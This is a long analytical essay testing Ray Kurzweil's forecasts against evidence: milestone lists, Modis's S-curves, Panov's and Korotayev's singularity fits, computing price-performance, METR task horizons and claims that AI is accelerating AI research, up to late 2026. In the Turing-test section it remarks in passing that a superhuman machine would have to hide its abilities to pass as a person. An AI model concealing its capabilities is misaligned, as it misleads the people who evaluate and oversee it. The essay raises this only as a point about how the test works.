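Kurzweil does not seem to have answered the question about cows. He and Myers argued in 2010, but about the brain. Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Responds To PZ Myers* quotes Kurzweil denying that he had proposed to work out the brain's design from the genome alone. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) replied that Kurzweil had supported his dates only with a vague appeal to exponential growth.

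Kurzweil had given a possible answer in 2006, when he wrote to Kevin Kelly that the charts show technology emerging smoothly from the biological evolution that produced "the technology creating species". On this view, he is entitled to follow human ancestry and ignore the cow's, because only human ancestry led to computers.

Following a single lineage is reasonable if the chart is meant to show how technology arose. It is not enough to support a law about evolution in general, because Kurzweil chose the lineage after he knew how it ended. Someone who studied only lottery winners would similarly learn nothing about the odds of winning. To find out whether evolution accelerates, a biologist would have to choose lineages without regard to what became of them.

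In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil also says what he thinks separated humans from other primates: a larger skull, a larger cerebral cortex and a thumb that can handle objects properly. He says these changes took only a few tens of thousands of bytes of genetic information. His idea of indirection depends on changes like these, because a capable hand and brain make tools possible. The chart includes upright walking, spoken language and stone tools, but none of the three physical changes has its own point. The entry for "Superfamily Hominoidea" marks the start of a new branch without showing what its members could do that their ancestors couldn't.

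A chart of only new abilities would be a better test of the law. Kurzweil would still need a rule for deciding which abilities count, and the rule would have to include abilities that humans lack, such as the echolocation of bats.

### When agreement between lists is evidence

If twelve people measure a table and each makes small mistakes, their average will probably be better than any single measurement, because some will read too high and others too low. But if they all use the same stretched tape measure, averaging won't remove the error it causes, however closely their measurements agree.

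The lists contain some errors peculiar to one compiler and others that the compilers share. Different geologists date the same rocks and fossils, so their agreement that life is around four billion years old is good evidence. Combining lists also protects against one compiler's odd tastes. But the compilers share a viewpoint when they decide what to include. The American Museum of Natural History's list has 20 events, and the last seven, which span 16 million years, are all about apes and people, ending with the pyramids and the voyage of Columbus. Grasslands spread across large parts of the continents in that time and changed how many animals lived, but that change isn't on the list.

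According to Modis's 2002 paper, only he and Boyer set out to name the 25 most significant milestones in the evolution of the universe. The museum and Sagan wanted to put events into a time perspective, and ending with human history is a good way to do that for human visitors or readers. Agreement between such lists shows that their compilers had similar audiences in mind.

Coren had his own theory, so his list can't count as the work of someone with no interest in the result. He studied evolution as a transfer of information, which is close to Kurzweil's approach. His list is strikingly regular, with all twelve gaps between 72 and 89 percent of the older event's age. The regularity could reflect a real pattern, or he may have been more likely to notice events that fitted one.

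Modis acknowledged in 2002 that his analysis took a human point of view, and he accepted that limit. He wrote that it concerned an "anthropic Universe", since it overlooked how complexity had developed elsewhere, and concluded that "the human point of view is all that counts!" He cited the physicist John Wheeler's argument that the laws of physics depend on the existence of consciousness for their validity. Even if Wheeler was right, that wouldn't show that the first apes changed the world more than the first grasses did. Restricting the analysis to the human point of view also leaves out most of life on Earth, as well as the rest of the universe.

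Lists made by a fixed rule would be better evidence. Modis mentions one by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who chose a few transitions in how living things store and pass on information. Their list includes ant and bee colonies as well as human language, so it doesn't follow a single line of descent. It has too few events to measure a trend, but it shows that biologists can choose milestones for reasons other than their place in human ancestry.

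The compilers also disagreed with Kurzweil about what comes next. In his 2006 review, Modis contrasted the Singularity with the two future milestones on Boyer's list, environmental devastation and human extinction. He suspected that many scientists would agree with Boyer about the devastation, and estimated that it would arrive between about 2008 and 2033.

### Human history without the animals

If Kurzweil dropped the biological events, he would still have a chart of human culture. On Modis's canonical list, it would run from rock art to the Internet, with ten gaps, each shorter than the last, that shrink from 16,600 years to 45. Myers's objection doesn't apply to this part, because anyone studying technology on Earth has to study mainly humans. But the tendency to forget older events would still affect the chart, and it would still rely heavily on Modis for recent centuries.

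Kurzweil's measurements of computing would be unaffected, since he took them from machines and prices. He would have to give up the claim that biology had been accelerating for billions of years and that technology continued the same curve. Faster invention over the last few thousand years could then have causes specific to human societies, such as larger populations, writing and trade, and would not support a law covering all of evolution.

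Kurzweil could try to argue for long-run acceleration from the epochs, which depend less on how biologists classify mammals. About 10 billion years passed between the Big Bang and the origin of life, about 3.5 billion between the origin of life and the first brains, and about half a billion between the first brains and stone tools. These intervals do get shorter, but three unequal intervals in random order have a one in six chance of running from longest to shortest, and Kurzweil chose the boundaries knowing that the sequence would end with technology.

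## Exponential, S-curve or hyperbola: rival fits, 2002 to 2026

Modis objected to Kurzweil's curves as well as his use of the lists. "Nothing in nature follows a pure exponential," he wrote in his 2006 review. He holds that natural growth follows S-curves and that an exponential describes only their early part. Kurzweil agrees that each method of computing follows an S-curve and that physics eventually limits computing as a whole. They disagree about how high that limit is and how soon growth will start to slow.

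### How an S-curve imitates an exponential

The rule that made the lily pads follow an S-curve can be written for continuous growth as the logistic equation:

dX/dt = rX(1 − X/M)

Here X is the growing quantity, M is its ceiling and r sets the pace. While X is tiny compared with M, the term in brackets is almost 1. The equation then reduces to dX/dt = rX, which is exponential growth. The full solution is

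X = M/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the time at which X reaches half its ceiling.

In his 2012 chapter, Modis calculated how far an exponential rises above the S-curve. When a quantity following the S-curve is at 10 percent of its ceiling, the exponential is 11 percent too high. At 13 percent of the ceiling it is 15 percent too high, and at 50 percent it is double the true value. Modis thinks most people would notice a 15 percent gap, so a quantity that still looks exponential is probably below 13 percent of its ceiling and has at least a sevenfold increase to come. Sevenfold is a minimum because a quantity at a millionth of its ceiling looks just as exponential.

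Kurzweil prints R² on his charts to show how well his exponentials fit. R² runs from 0 to 1, and a value near 1 suggests a close fit. Modis objects that a steep line and an almost flat one can be perfectly correlated. His example is a little unfair, because the usual way of fitting a line also matches its slope, but he is right that a high R² doesn't show which curve the data follow. In the lily pad example, an exponential fitted on a logarithmic scale to steps 0 through 9 has an R² of 0.999. Extended to step 13, it gives about 6,500 pads on a lake with room for 1,000.

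For US economic output, Modis used a different measure, chi-square, which adds up the squared differences between curve and data. It came to 1,112 for an S-curve and 3,250 for an exponential, so he concluded that growth would slow from 2013 onward. Chi-square is a better guide than correlation, but the comparison is still biased towards the S-curve, because an exponential is an S-curve with an infinitely high ceiling, so the best S-curve can never fit worse than the best exponential.

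### From a knee to a ceiling

Modis recognised that an exponential has no "knee". He used the knee anyway, redefining it as the level at which people start to find growth explosive. If that level is usually a certain share of the final ceiling, anyone who can locate the knee can work out the ceiling. He estimated the share from three cases:

| Growth process | Knee as a share of the ceiling, 2006 review | Same, 2012 chapter |
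|---|---|---|
| World population | 28% or 8%, depending on when the "explosion" began | 8% |
| US oil production, cumulative | 10% | 7% |
| Transistors per chip | 3% | 12.5% |

Modis concluded from the 2006 figures that growth after the knee is a factor of about 30, and certainly less than 100. One of Kurzweil's charts shows supercomputers reaching 6 × 10²³ operations per second in 2045. Modis took that as the knee and put the ceiling below 10²⁵. Kurzweil's ceiling is 10⁵⁰, which comes from the physical limit for a kilogram of matter.

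These cases are too weak to support a gap of 25 powers of ten. The ceiling for transistors was a forecast, and the knee's share rose from 3 to 12.5 percent between the two publications because Modis expected fewer remaining doublings. For population, the share depends on which historian's date he uses.

Supercomputer speeds also provide a direct test of Modis's rule. Kurzweil thought technology was just reaching the knee in 2005, when the fastest machine performed about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. In 2022 the fastest performed 1.1 × 10¹⁸, about 4,000 times as many. If 2005 was the knee, the rule had failed by 2022. Modis avoids this by putting the knee in 2045, but the rule can produce almost any ceiling if its user can choose the knee.

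Modis also argues that the ceiling will be low because people will stop wanting more computing power, just as they stopped wanting thinner pocket calculators. That is possible, but it is a guess about demand that the mathematics of S-curves doesn't support.

### Kurzweil's and Vinge's replies

Kurzweil and Vinge both commented on Modis's chapter in the same book. Kurzweil complained that Modis had borrowed the point about S-curves from him and then used it against a claim he had never made, that every exponential continues forever. His law is only that new paradigms keep information technologies growing exponentially. He accepts that physics sets a limit, but calculates that computing can still improve "trillions fold", about as much as it already has.

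By this standard, several of Modis's examples are beside the point. The number of internet users has to level off because the number of people is limited, so Kurzweil would count bits instead. Transistors per chip belong to a single paradigm. Kurzweil also dismisses economic output as irrelevant to his thesis, but this is less convincing because Modis was reanalysing a chart from Kurzweil's own book.

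Kurzweil adds that software has improved too. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors account for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. One benchmark at two dates can't establish an exponential, but it does show that computers can become more capable even if hardware stops improving.

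Modis had anticipated the argument about new paradigms, pointing out that a series of small S-curves can add up to one large S-curve. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves, but both processes ended. Kurzweil is too quick to call this irrelevant, since a large S-curve would limit the succession of paradigms he relies on.

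But Modis can't tell how high the large curve will go. Fitting world population since 1900 gave him a ceiling of about 9 billion, while fitting it since the time of Christ gave him 1.75 trillion, to be reached around 2700. He admits that the uncertainty is very large when the data cover only the start of a curve.

US oil production, one of Modis's best examples, later followed the pattern Kurzweil describes, in which a new method replaces an exhausted one, although Kurzweil's law doesn't claim to cover the oil industry. The S-curve Modis fitted to cumulative production implies that annual output should have kept falling after its peak around 1970. Drillers then combined hydraulic fracturing with horizontal wells, and since 2018 annual output has been above the 1970 record.

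Vinge asked the more useful question of how much computing power and software would be enough to create superhuman intelligence, and whether progress will get that far. A ceiling on computing power would prevent this only if it were below the amount needed. Kurzweil estimates that the human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. By that estimate, a single machine at Modis's ceiling of 10²⁵ would have the capacity of a billion brains, so superhuman machines could be possible even if Modis is right about the ceiling.

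### How Modis's own forecasts turned out

Modis made several forecasts in 2012 that can now be checked:

| Quantity | Modis's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Internet users, United States | Ceiling already reached at 72% of people | More than 90% by the mid-2020s |
| Internet users, European Union | Not much above 67% | More than 90% by the mid-2020s |
| Internet users, rest of the world | From 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years | About 60% by 2022 |
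| Transistors per chip | At most 8 times more, with a ceiling by the late 2020s | About 30 times more by 2023 |

He expected internet use to grow enormously in Africa, China and India eventually, but only after about a decade of slow growth. Instead, the number of users worldwide more than doubled between 2012 and 2022. Internet use is following an S-curve, as he said, but he set the ceiling far too low.

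The starting point for transistor counts is Intel's 2012 Poulson processor, which had 3.1 billion transistors. Apple's M3 Max of 2023 had 92 billion on one piece of silicon. The chips are not strictly comparable, because Apple's includes a large graphics processor, but the increase is nearly four times what Modis allowed. That is a doubling every 2.2 years, only slightly slower than the two years of Moore's law.

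Modis also treated Windows XP as the midpoint of Microsoft's operating systems because it had gone longest without a successor. Windows 10 later went more than six years without one, about a year longer than XP.

The method has worked elsewhere. Using figures up to 1988, Modis projected that AIDS would level off at 2.3 percent of all US deaths, when other forecasts ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic. The data for the next few years followed his curve closely, until the share began to fall after 1995. With chips and the internet, however, he erred each time by predicting an end to growth far too early.

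### Two forecasts from 28 milestones

Modis also extended the trend in his 28 canonical milestones. He took the change that his formula assigns to each one and fitted both an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that describes the growth rate of an S-curve. Each fit gives dates for the five milestones after the Internet, which he placed in 1995:

| Milestone | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
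| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

The first fit is exponential per milestone, not per year. Each wait is a little less than half the one before, so the waits add up to a finite total, and infinitely many milestones would arrive by about 2023. Plotted against calendar time, this fit is a hyperbola. Kurzweil made no such forecast, and he had said that extending the log-log charts into the future was invalid. But his own figures are no easier to reconcile with the record. If the rate of milestones had doubled every ten years, as he says the paradigm-shift rate does, the 45-year wait before the Internet implies about eight more milestones by the end of 2026.

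In 2006 Modis also got different estimates from different methods, although he described them as in good agreement. His rule about knees put the next milestone 13 years after the Internet, while his logistic fit put it 38 years after.

By 2021 all five dates from the exponential fit had passed. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, first published in 2022, Modis (2024) reported that none of the five milestones had appeared. He saw many smaller advances, but none comparable to the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy. He took this as support for the logistic fit, and argued that complexity was at its peak and would soon decline, as it does when cream mixes into coffee. The swirls halfway through are hard to describe, while the separate layers at the start and the uniform mixture at the end are simple. The analogy is weak because a cup of coffee is left to itself,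 while the Earth receives constant energy from the Sun.

### Whether AI is the next milestone

In the 2022 paper, Modis suggested that AI, robotics, nanotechnology and a human mission to Mars might together form the milestone of 2033. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he instead counted AI alone as a milestone, comparable in importance to the Internet, and dated it to 2023.

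AI in 2023 is a reasonable choice, since it was already more widely used then than the Internet was in 1995, his date for the Internet, when fewer than one person in a hundred was online. But it fits neither forecast well. AI came 28 years after the Internet, which is ten years earlier than the logistic fit predicted and fourteen years later than the exponential fit predicted.

The wait was also shorter than the 45 years before the Internet, which by Modis's formula means the rate of change was still rising. His new fit puts the peak at about the time of AI, rather than in the mid-1990s as the old one did. Both times the peak fell close to the latest milestone, so it may move again if another arrives early. He now expects the next milestone around 2050 to 2052, instead of 2078.

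Modis largely decided for himself what counted as a milestone. Three of his four lists came from his 2002 study. The fourth contained 25 milestones that ChatGPT supplied and he checked and edited, so part of the evidence on AI's importance came from an AI system. He emailed more than a hundred Nobel laureates. Two of them, along with a physicist and a chemical engineer, each suggested one or two additions, and he took this as tacit approval of the rest of the list.

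A defender of the exponential fit could propose the smartphone in 2007, gene editing with CRISPR in 2012 and messenger RNA vaccines in 2020 as the predicted milestones. Modis would probably call these minor, but he has no measure of importance that would settle the matter, so whether an event fulfils a forecast is a matter of opinion even though the forecasts give exact years.

### Panov's scaling law

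The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had meanwhile made his own list. Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, identified 19 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life four billion years ago to the information revolution of 1950. He found that their dates roughly follow the formula

tₙ = t* − T/aⁿ

where tₙ is the date of revolution number n, T is the length of the whole period, and each phase is shorter than the previous one by the factor a. The phases therefore close in on a final date, t*. His best fit has a = 2.67, give or take 0.15, and t* = 2004, give or take 15 years. The early phases match well. On his list, 2.5 billion years passed between the origin of life and the oxygen crisis, when bacteria filled the air with what was then a poison. The next phase should have lasted about 940 million years, and it lasted 930 million.

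Panov warned that the formula only describes the data and can't support serious predictions about the far future. Extending it one step into the past implies that chemistry took five to seven billion years to produce the first life, longer than the Earth has existed. The evidence from Earth leaves less than 200 million years for this step. Panov proposed that the chemistry began on older planets and that life reached Earth through space. A simpler explanation is that the pattern doesn't extend beyond his list.

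### Korotayev's hyperbola

Andrey Korotayev compared Panov's list with Modis's in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018). He divided one by each gap to get a rate of events per year, then looked for the final date that gave the best fit. For Modis's milestones, leaving out the Big Bang, the result was

y = 2.054/(2029 − t)

where y is the rate in year t. Panov's list gave almost the same equation, with 1.886 on top and a final date of 2027. R² was 0.999 in both cases. A republished version of the analysis, Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, shows that an exponential fitted to Modis's milestones has an R² of only 0.28. Korotayev is therefore right that the milestones follow a hyperbola, not the exponential that Kurzweil describes.

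He was astonished that Modis's and Panov's lists agreed so closely, because they had no sources in common. But any compiler who spaces events evenly in logarithmic time will get a hyperbola with an R² of 1, whatever happened in history. Even if nothing accelerated, a chronicler who forgets old events at random would typically get an R² of about 0.97.

R² doesn't help identify the date either. Moving the final date in Korotayev's fit to Modis's milestones from 2029 to 2000 or 2045 leaves R² at 0.999 when rounded, and moving it to 2100 lowers it only to 0.998. The older milestones fit all these dates, so the choice between them depends almost entirely on the last few milestones.

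Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, refitted both lists and concluded that a reliable date is "almost impossible" to estimate. In their example, based on earlier work on population, Charlemagne would have expected a singularity in 300 years using data up to the year 800, while Napoleon would have expected one in 30.

Korotayev's equation also implies dates for new milestones, though he doesn't calculate them. The wait for each milestone should be about half the time remaining until 2029, so milestones should have followed the Internet around 2012, 2020 and 2024, with another due around the end of 2026. If AI is the only milestone since the Internet, milestones are already arriving more slowly than the equation predicts.

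### A slowdown instead of an infinity

Korotayev reads the date at which a hyperbola reaches infinity as a sign that acceleration must end. He draws a comparison with world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that population had followed a hyperbola since AD 1, and that the curve would reach infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth began to fall behind the curve in the early 1970s, and about 8.3 billion people were alive on the predicted date. Korotayev thinks that global development as a whole has also already begun to slow.

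He supports this by noting that population growth and invention promote each other. During human history, population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 from one of Panov's revolutions to the next, while the time between revolutions shrank by a similar factor. If population drives the pace of change, slower population growth should mean slower acceleration.

Korotayev is right that no real quantity can follow a hyperbola to infinity. Growth could instead level off, or it could continue as a fast exponential, as Kurzweil expects. The link between growth and population would also weaken if machines took over much of the inventing, since their numbers don't depend on the birth rate.

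Bellina and colleagues reject both readings of the final date. In their model, new things arise from combinations of existing ones, so the more there are, the faster new ones appear. The model reaches infinity at a finite date only because it treats this growth as a smooth flow. If new things are added in separate steps, as happens in reality, the total is finite at every step. The model also contains no limits on resources, so it can't be used to predict when growth will start to slow.

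Other estimates of the turning point vary widely. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, which also covers economic and financial data, puts it at 2052, give or take ten years, and suggests that the transition may already have begun. In an interview with HSE University in Moscow, Korotayev said that a singularity had occurred in 2018 and that the world was now decelerating. He expects a new acceleration to start in 2030 and lead to another singularity in 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years.

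Patent counts don't depend on anyone's choice of great events. Bellina and colleagues found that the number of US patents grew very rapidly until about 1860 and has since grown exponentially, which means the curve doesn't reach infinity at a finite date. This is closer to Kurzweil's account than to a hyperbola, although the count gives minor inventions the same weight as major ones such as the transistor.

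## How the measurable predictions have fared, 2001 to 2026

Researchers can track the price of computing as directly as they count patents. Kurzweil also gave dates for human-level AI, medical advances and machines inside the body. Several have passed, and the most famous is three years away.

### Computing per dollar

In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the computing speed a dollar buys was doubling every year, and that the growth rate was itself growing. Yearly doubling alone would have multiplied that speed by about 262,000 between 2005 and 2023. The curve he had fitted to 49 machines gives about 220,000. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil puts the actual increase at about 11,200-fold, or one doubling every sixteen months. That is about a twentieth of the increase he had forecast.

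The book's chart covers 1939 to 2023 and shows a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, whereas the points on Kurzweil's 2001 chart curved upward. The new chart leaves out the machines before 1939, whose slow progress formed the flat beginning of the old curve. But that omission can't explain why growth slowed when he had predicted it would speed up. By his own figures, the doubling time was one year in 2001 and averaged sixteen months afterward.

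Independent measurements are lower still. *Chip performance per dollar*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar rose by about 49 percent a year after inflation. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 2007 to 2025. Performance per dollar, not adjusted for inflation, grew by 40.8 percent a year for 16-bit arithmetic and 31.3 percent for the more precise 32-bit arithmetic.

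Small differences in doubling time become very large over two decades:

| Source of the estimate | Doubling time | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 1 year | 1,000,000 times |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | 16 months | 33,000 times |
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | about 3,000 times |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | 2.0 years | about 940 times |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit | 2.5 years | about 230 times |

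Epoch AI's estimate covers only twelve quarters, and its margin of error runs from about 500 to 25,000 times. Kurzweil's figure is higher partly because he plots the best price-performance achieved, while Epoch AI averages over what buyers bought. The result also depends on what counts as a calculation. Chip designers have gained a lot of speed by making arithmetic less precise, which suits neural networks but not every scientific problem. For 64-bit arithmetic, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that speed doubled only every 2 to 3.8 years, even before allowing for rising prices.

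*Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a LessWrong post, defends Kurzweil's original curve against estimates that computing power per dollar doubles every two to three years. It adds a 2023 graphics card, the AMD RX 7600, to his plot and finds that the trend has continued with almost no slowdown since 1900. The card cost $269 and performs about 21 trillion calculations per second, or roughly 8 × 10¹³ for $1,000. Kurzweil's formula gives about 10¹⁶ for that year, which is about a hundred times higher. That gap is easy to overlook on a chart that spans more than twenty powers of ten.

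The slowdown may be fairly recent. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the long, rapid decline in the cost of computing had continued but had slowed since the mid-2010s.

Kurzweil chose 2045 as the date of the Singularity because he expected $1,000 to buy about 10²⁶ calculations per second by then, with the world spending a trillion dollars a year on computing. Epoch AI's figures for late 2025 imply that $1,000 buys about 9 × 10¹³ sixteen-bit calculations per second, which is about forty doublings short. If each doubling takes 1.7 years, computing would not reach Kurzweil's figure until the mid-2090s. Spending ten times as much would bring the date forward by only about six years.

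Kurzweil could answer that better software makes up for slower progress in hardware, and the evidence from AI supports this. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark was falling by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate the price halves every four or five months, much faster than anything he claimed for computers. But the record covers only a few years and measures something different from the curve he used to set his date.

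### The forecast for 2029

Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and he has never changed the date. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) notes that he bet Mitch Kapor $20,000 on the prediction, and that neuroscientists and AI researchers objected that people had almost no idea how to build such a machine. In September 2026 he still expected human-level AI around 2029 and the Singularity by 2045, according to *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* on the Hungarian site itmania.hu.

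In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times all human intelligence. He now says that people will increase their intelligence a millionfold by 2045. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but if everyone shared the machines equally, the 2005 figure would mean a billionfold increase per person. He has kept the date but now expects a change about a thousand times smaller.

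Machines are now close to human level in some kinds of work and beyond it in others. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task a system can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve showing how a system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The system's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

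*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, mostly in software, with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest was about an hour. The paper estimates that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the doubling time from 2019 to 2025 at a little over six months. Kurzweil claimed this kind of increase in the growth rate for computing, but chip prices don't show it.

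AI systems are weaker at tasks where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's harder tests. In one, AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. In the other, the models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kurzweil's standard includes tasks like these, since he says a machine that passes a valid test must have human language and common sense. He also expects such a machine to be far better than the best humans in most fields by then, so it would have to hide its abilities to pass as a person.

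Other people's forecasts have moved towards Kurzweil's date, and some are now earlier. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in November 2026 that "Minimal AGI", his term for a system that can do the thinking tasks people typically can, was more likely than not before 2028. The economist John Quiggin disagrees. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), he republished his sceptical 2005 review of Kurzweil and compared superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always said to be twenty years away. The comparison is hard to defend for software and mathematics, where AI systems have gone from failing at short tasks to outperforming experts within a few years, but easier for work that requires judgement about what is worth doing.

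If human-level AI arrives by 2029, Kurzweil will deserve credit for a date that most experts once considered far too early. But he expected researchers to get there by first working out how the brain functions, and he expected ordinary computers to have the capacity of a brain by then. Companies instead trained neural networks on huge amounts of text, in data centres that cost billions of dollars. They reached the necessary computing power largely by spending more, which partly hid the slower fall in the price of computing.

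Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, a Croatian reprint of a Popular Mechanics article, gives a simpler version of Kurzweil's reasoning, in which human-level AI would arrive once machines could perform a trillion operations per second. A supercomputer had already done that by 1997, and Kurzweil's own estimate for the brain was 20,000 times higher, so this can't be how he arrived at 2029.

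A correct date would support the view that computing and AI improve exponentially and that such trends are useful for forecasting. It would be very little evidence for the rest of the six epochs, since someone who rejected Kurzweil's account of biology could have made the same forecast from computing trends alone.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The law depends on better tools leading to faster progress. AI research offers a test of this, and chips offer an older one, with a discouraging result for Kurzweil. His equations make price-performance grow faster as spending rises. By Epoch AI's figures, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025. Engineers also have far better computers for designing chips than they had in 2001. Yet the doubling time has lengthened, which suggests that each improvement has become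 harder to find and that this has outweighed the benefit of better tools.

The first careful measurements for software also went against Kurzweil's predictions. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found that newer models seem to speed programmers up. By July, METR (2026) was citing researchers' own estimates that AI had made them two or four times as productive, but it warned readers to treat such estimates with great caution, a warning the 2025 trial supports.

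Faster programming doesn't necessarily mean faster progress in AI, since researchers also wait for experiments to run. In October 2026, METR studied progress directly at Anthropic, a leading AI company. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away.

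Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The blogger nostalgebraist proposed another explanation for Anthropic's jump in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody credited that jump to AI doing research, because the AI systems of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic's jump came a year later and was about the same size, so it may have had the same cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) likewise found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and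 attributed it to reasoning models. On this explanation each company sped up once, whereas the feedback Kurzweil describes should keep increasing the pace.

In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of how well 13 of its models predicted a fixed sample of the company's own computer code after pretraining, the first stage of training. The measure, log-perplexity, falls as predictions improve. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR with Tom Cunningham, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

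The factor of seven is large partly because the earlier rate was low. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from later stages of training. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, using computing power it had not yet used. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI took the measurements.

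The jump also doesn't show up in broader measures of what the models can do. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation, that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. When Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan, published the company's pretraining record in December, he noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

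Google DeepMind had reached a more cautious conclusion in October. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that the company had found no significant acceleration in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company attributed its newest model's unusually good results to more computing power and investment. But at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in recent gains.

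DeepMind's index is better evidence than OpenAI's because it covers the finished models and did not start from a slump. It weighs against a general sevenfold acceleration, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one, particularly at a company that uses AI differently. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, its improvement should slow in 2027 once the backlog is gone. If better AI is producing better AI, the pace should keep rising, and at several companies. By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI helps AI researchers, but not yet that the help compounds as the law requires.

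### Medicine, nanotechnology and brain interfaces

Kurzweil's predictions have done worst where the technology has to work inside a body. The cost of sequencing a person's genome, a related trend, did follow his law closely. In the 2024 book he says it has fallen by about 99.997 percent since 2005, which is fifteen halvings in eighteen years, slightly faster than his figure for computing.

Treatments have not improved nearly that fast. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil had high hopes for drugs that stop tumours from growing blood vessels. In one of the book's dialogues, a woman from the future tells him that such treatments have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer, and he answers that he wasn't willing to predict that. The drugs help some patients, but cancer still kills about 600,000 Americans a year. Cheap gene sequencing doesn't shorten the years it takes to find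 out whether a drug keeps people alive.

His predicted date for halting ageing has also moved. In 2009 he wrote in *The Sun* that people would have the means to halt and then reverse ageing in around twenty years, or by about 2029. *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* (Hopewell, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he said ageing could stop being a one-way process within about a decade, or by about 2036. Kurzweil expects computer simulations of biology to replace much of the slow testing. They may well speed up the search for drugs, but researchers would first have to run tests in patients to show that the simulations predict what happens in them.

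Nanotechnology has fallen further behind Kurzweil's schedule. In the 2005 book, he expected robots the size of blood cells to be scanning the brain from inside its capillaries in the 2020s. Nobody has built one that could do this. The 2024 book places "maturing nanotechnology" in the 2030s, roughly a decade later. This delay threatens the six epochs more than a late cure for cancer would, because Kurzweil's merger of people and machines depends on reaching billions of neurons without surgery.

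Kurzweil's latest forecast for brain interfaces, made in 2024, is that within the coming decade simple ones will affect daily life much as smartphones do. It is too early to judge. Surgeons have implanted devices that let paralysed people control a computer by thought, but only in a small number of patients. Healthy people have much less reason to accept brain surgery, so non-surgical devices, such as the one Subsense is developing, matter to his timetable. If AI reaches human level in 2029 and the interfaces take decades longer, people will not be able to merge with AI until long after it has matched them.

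### Keeping score

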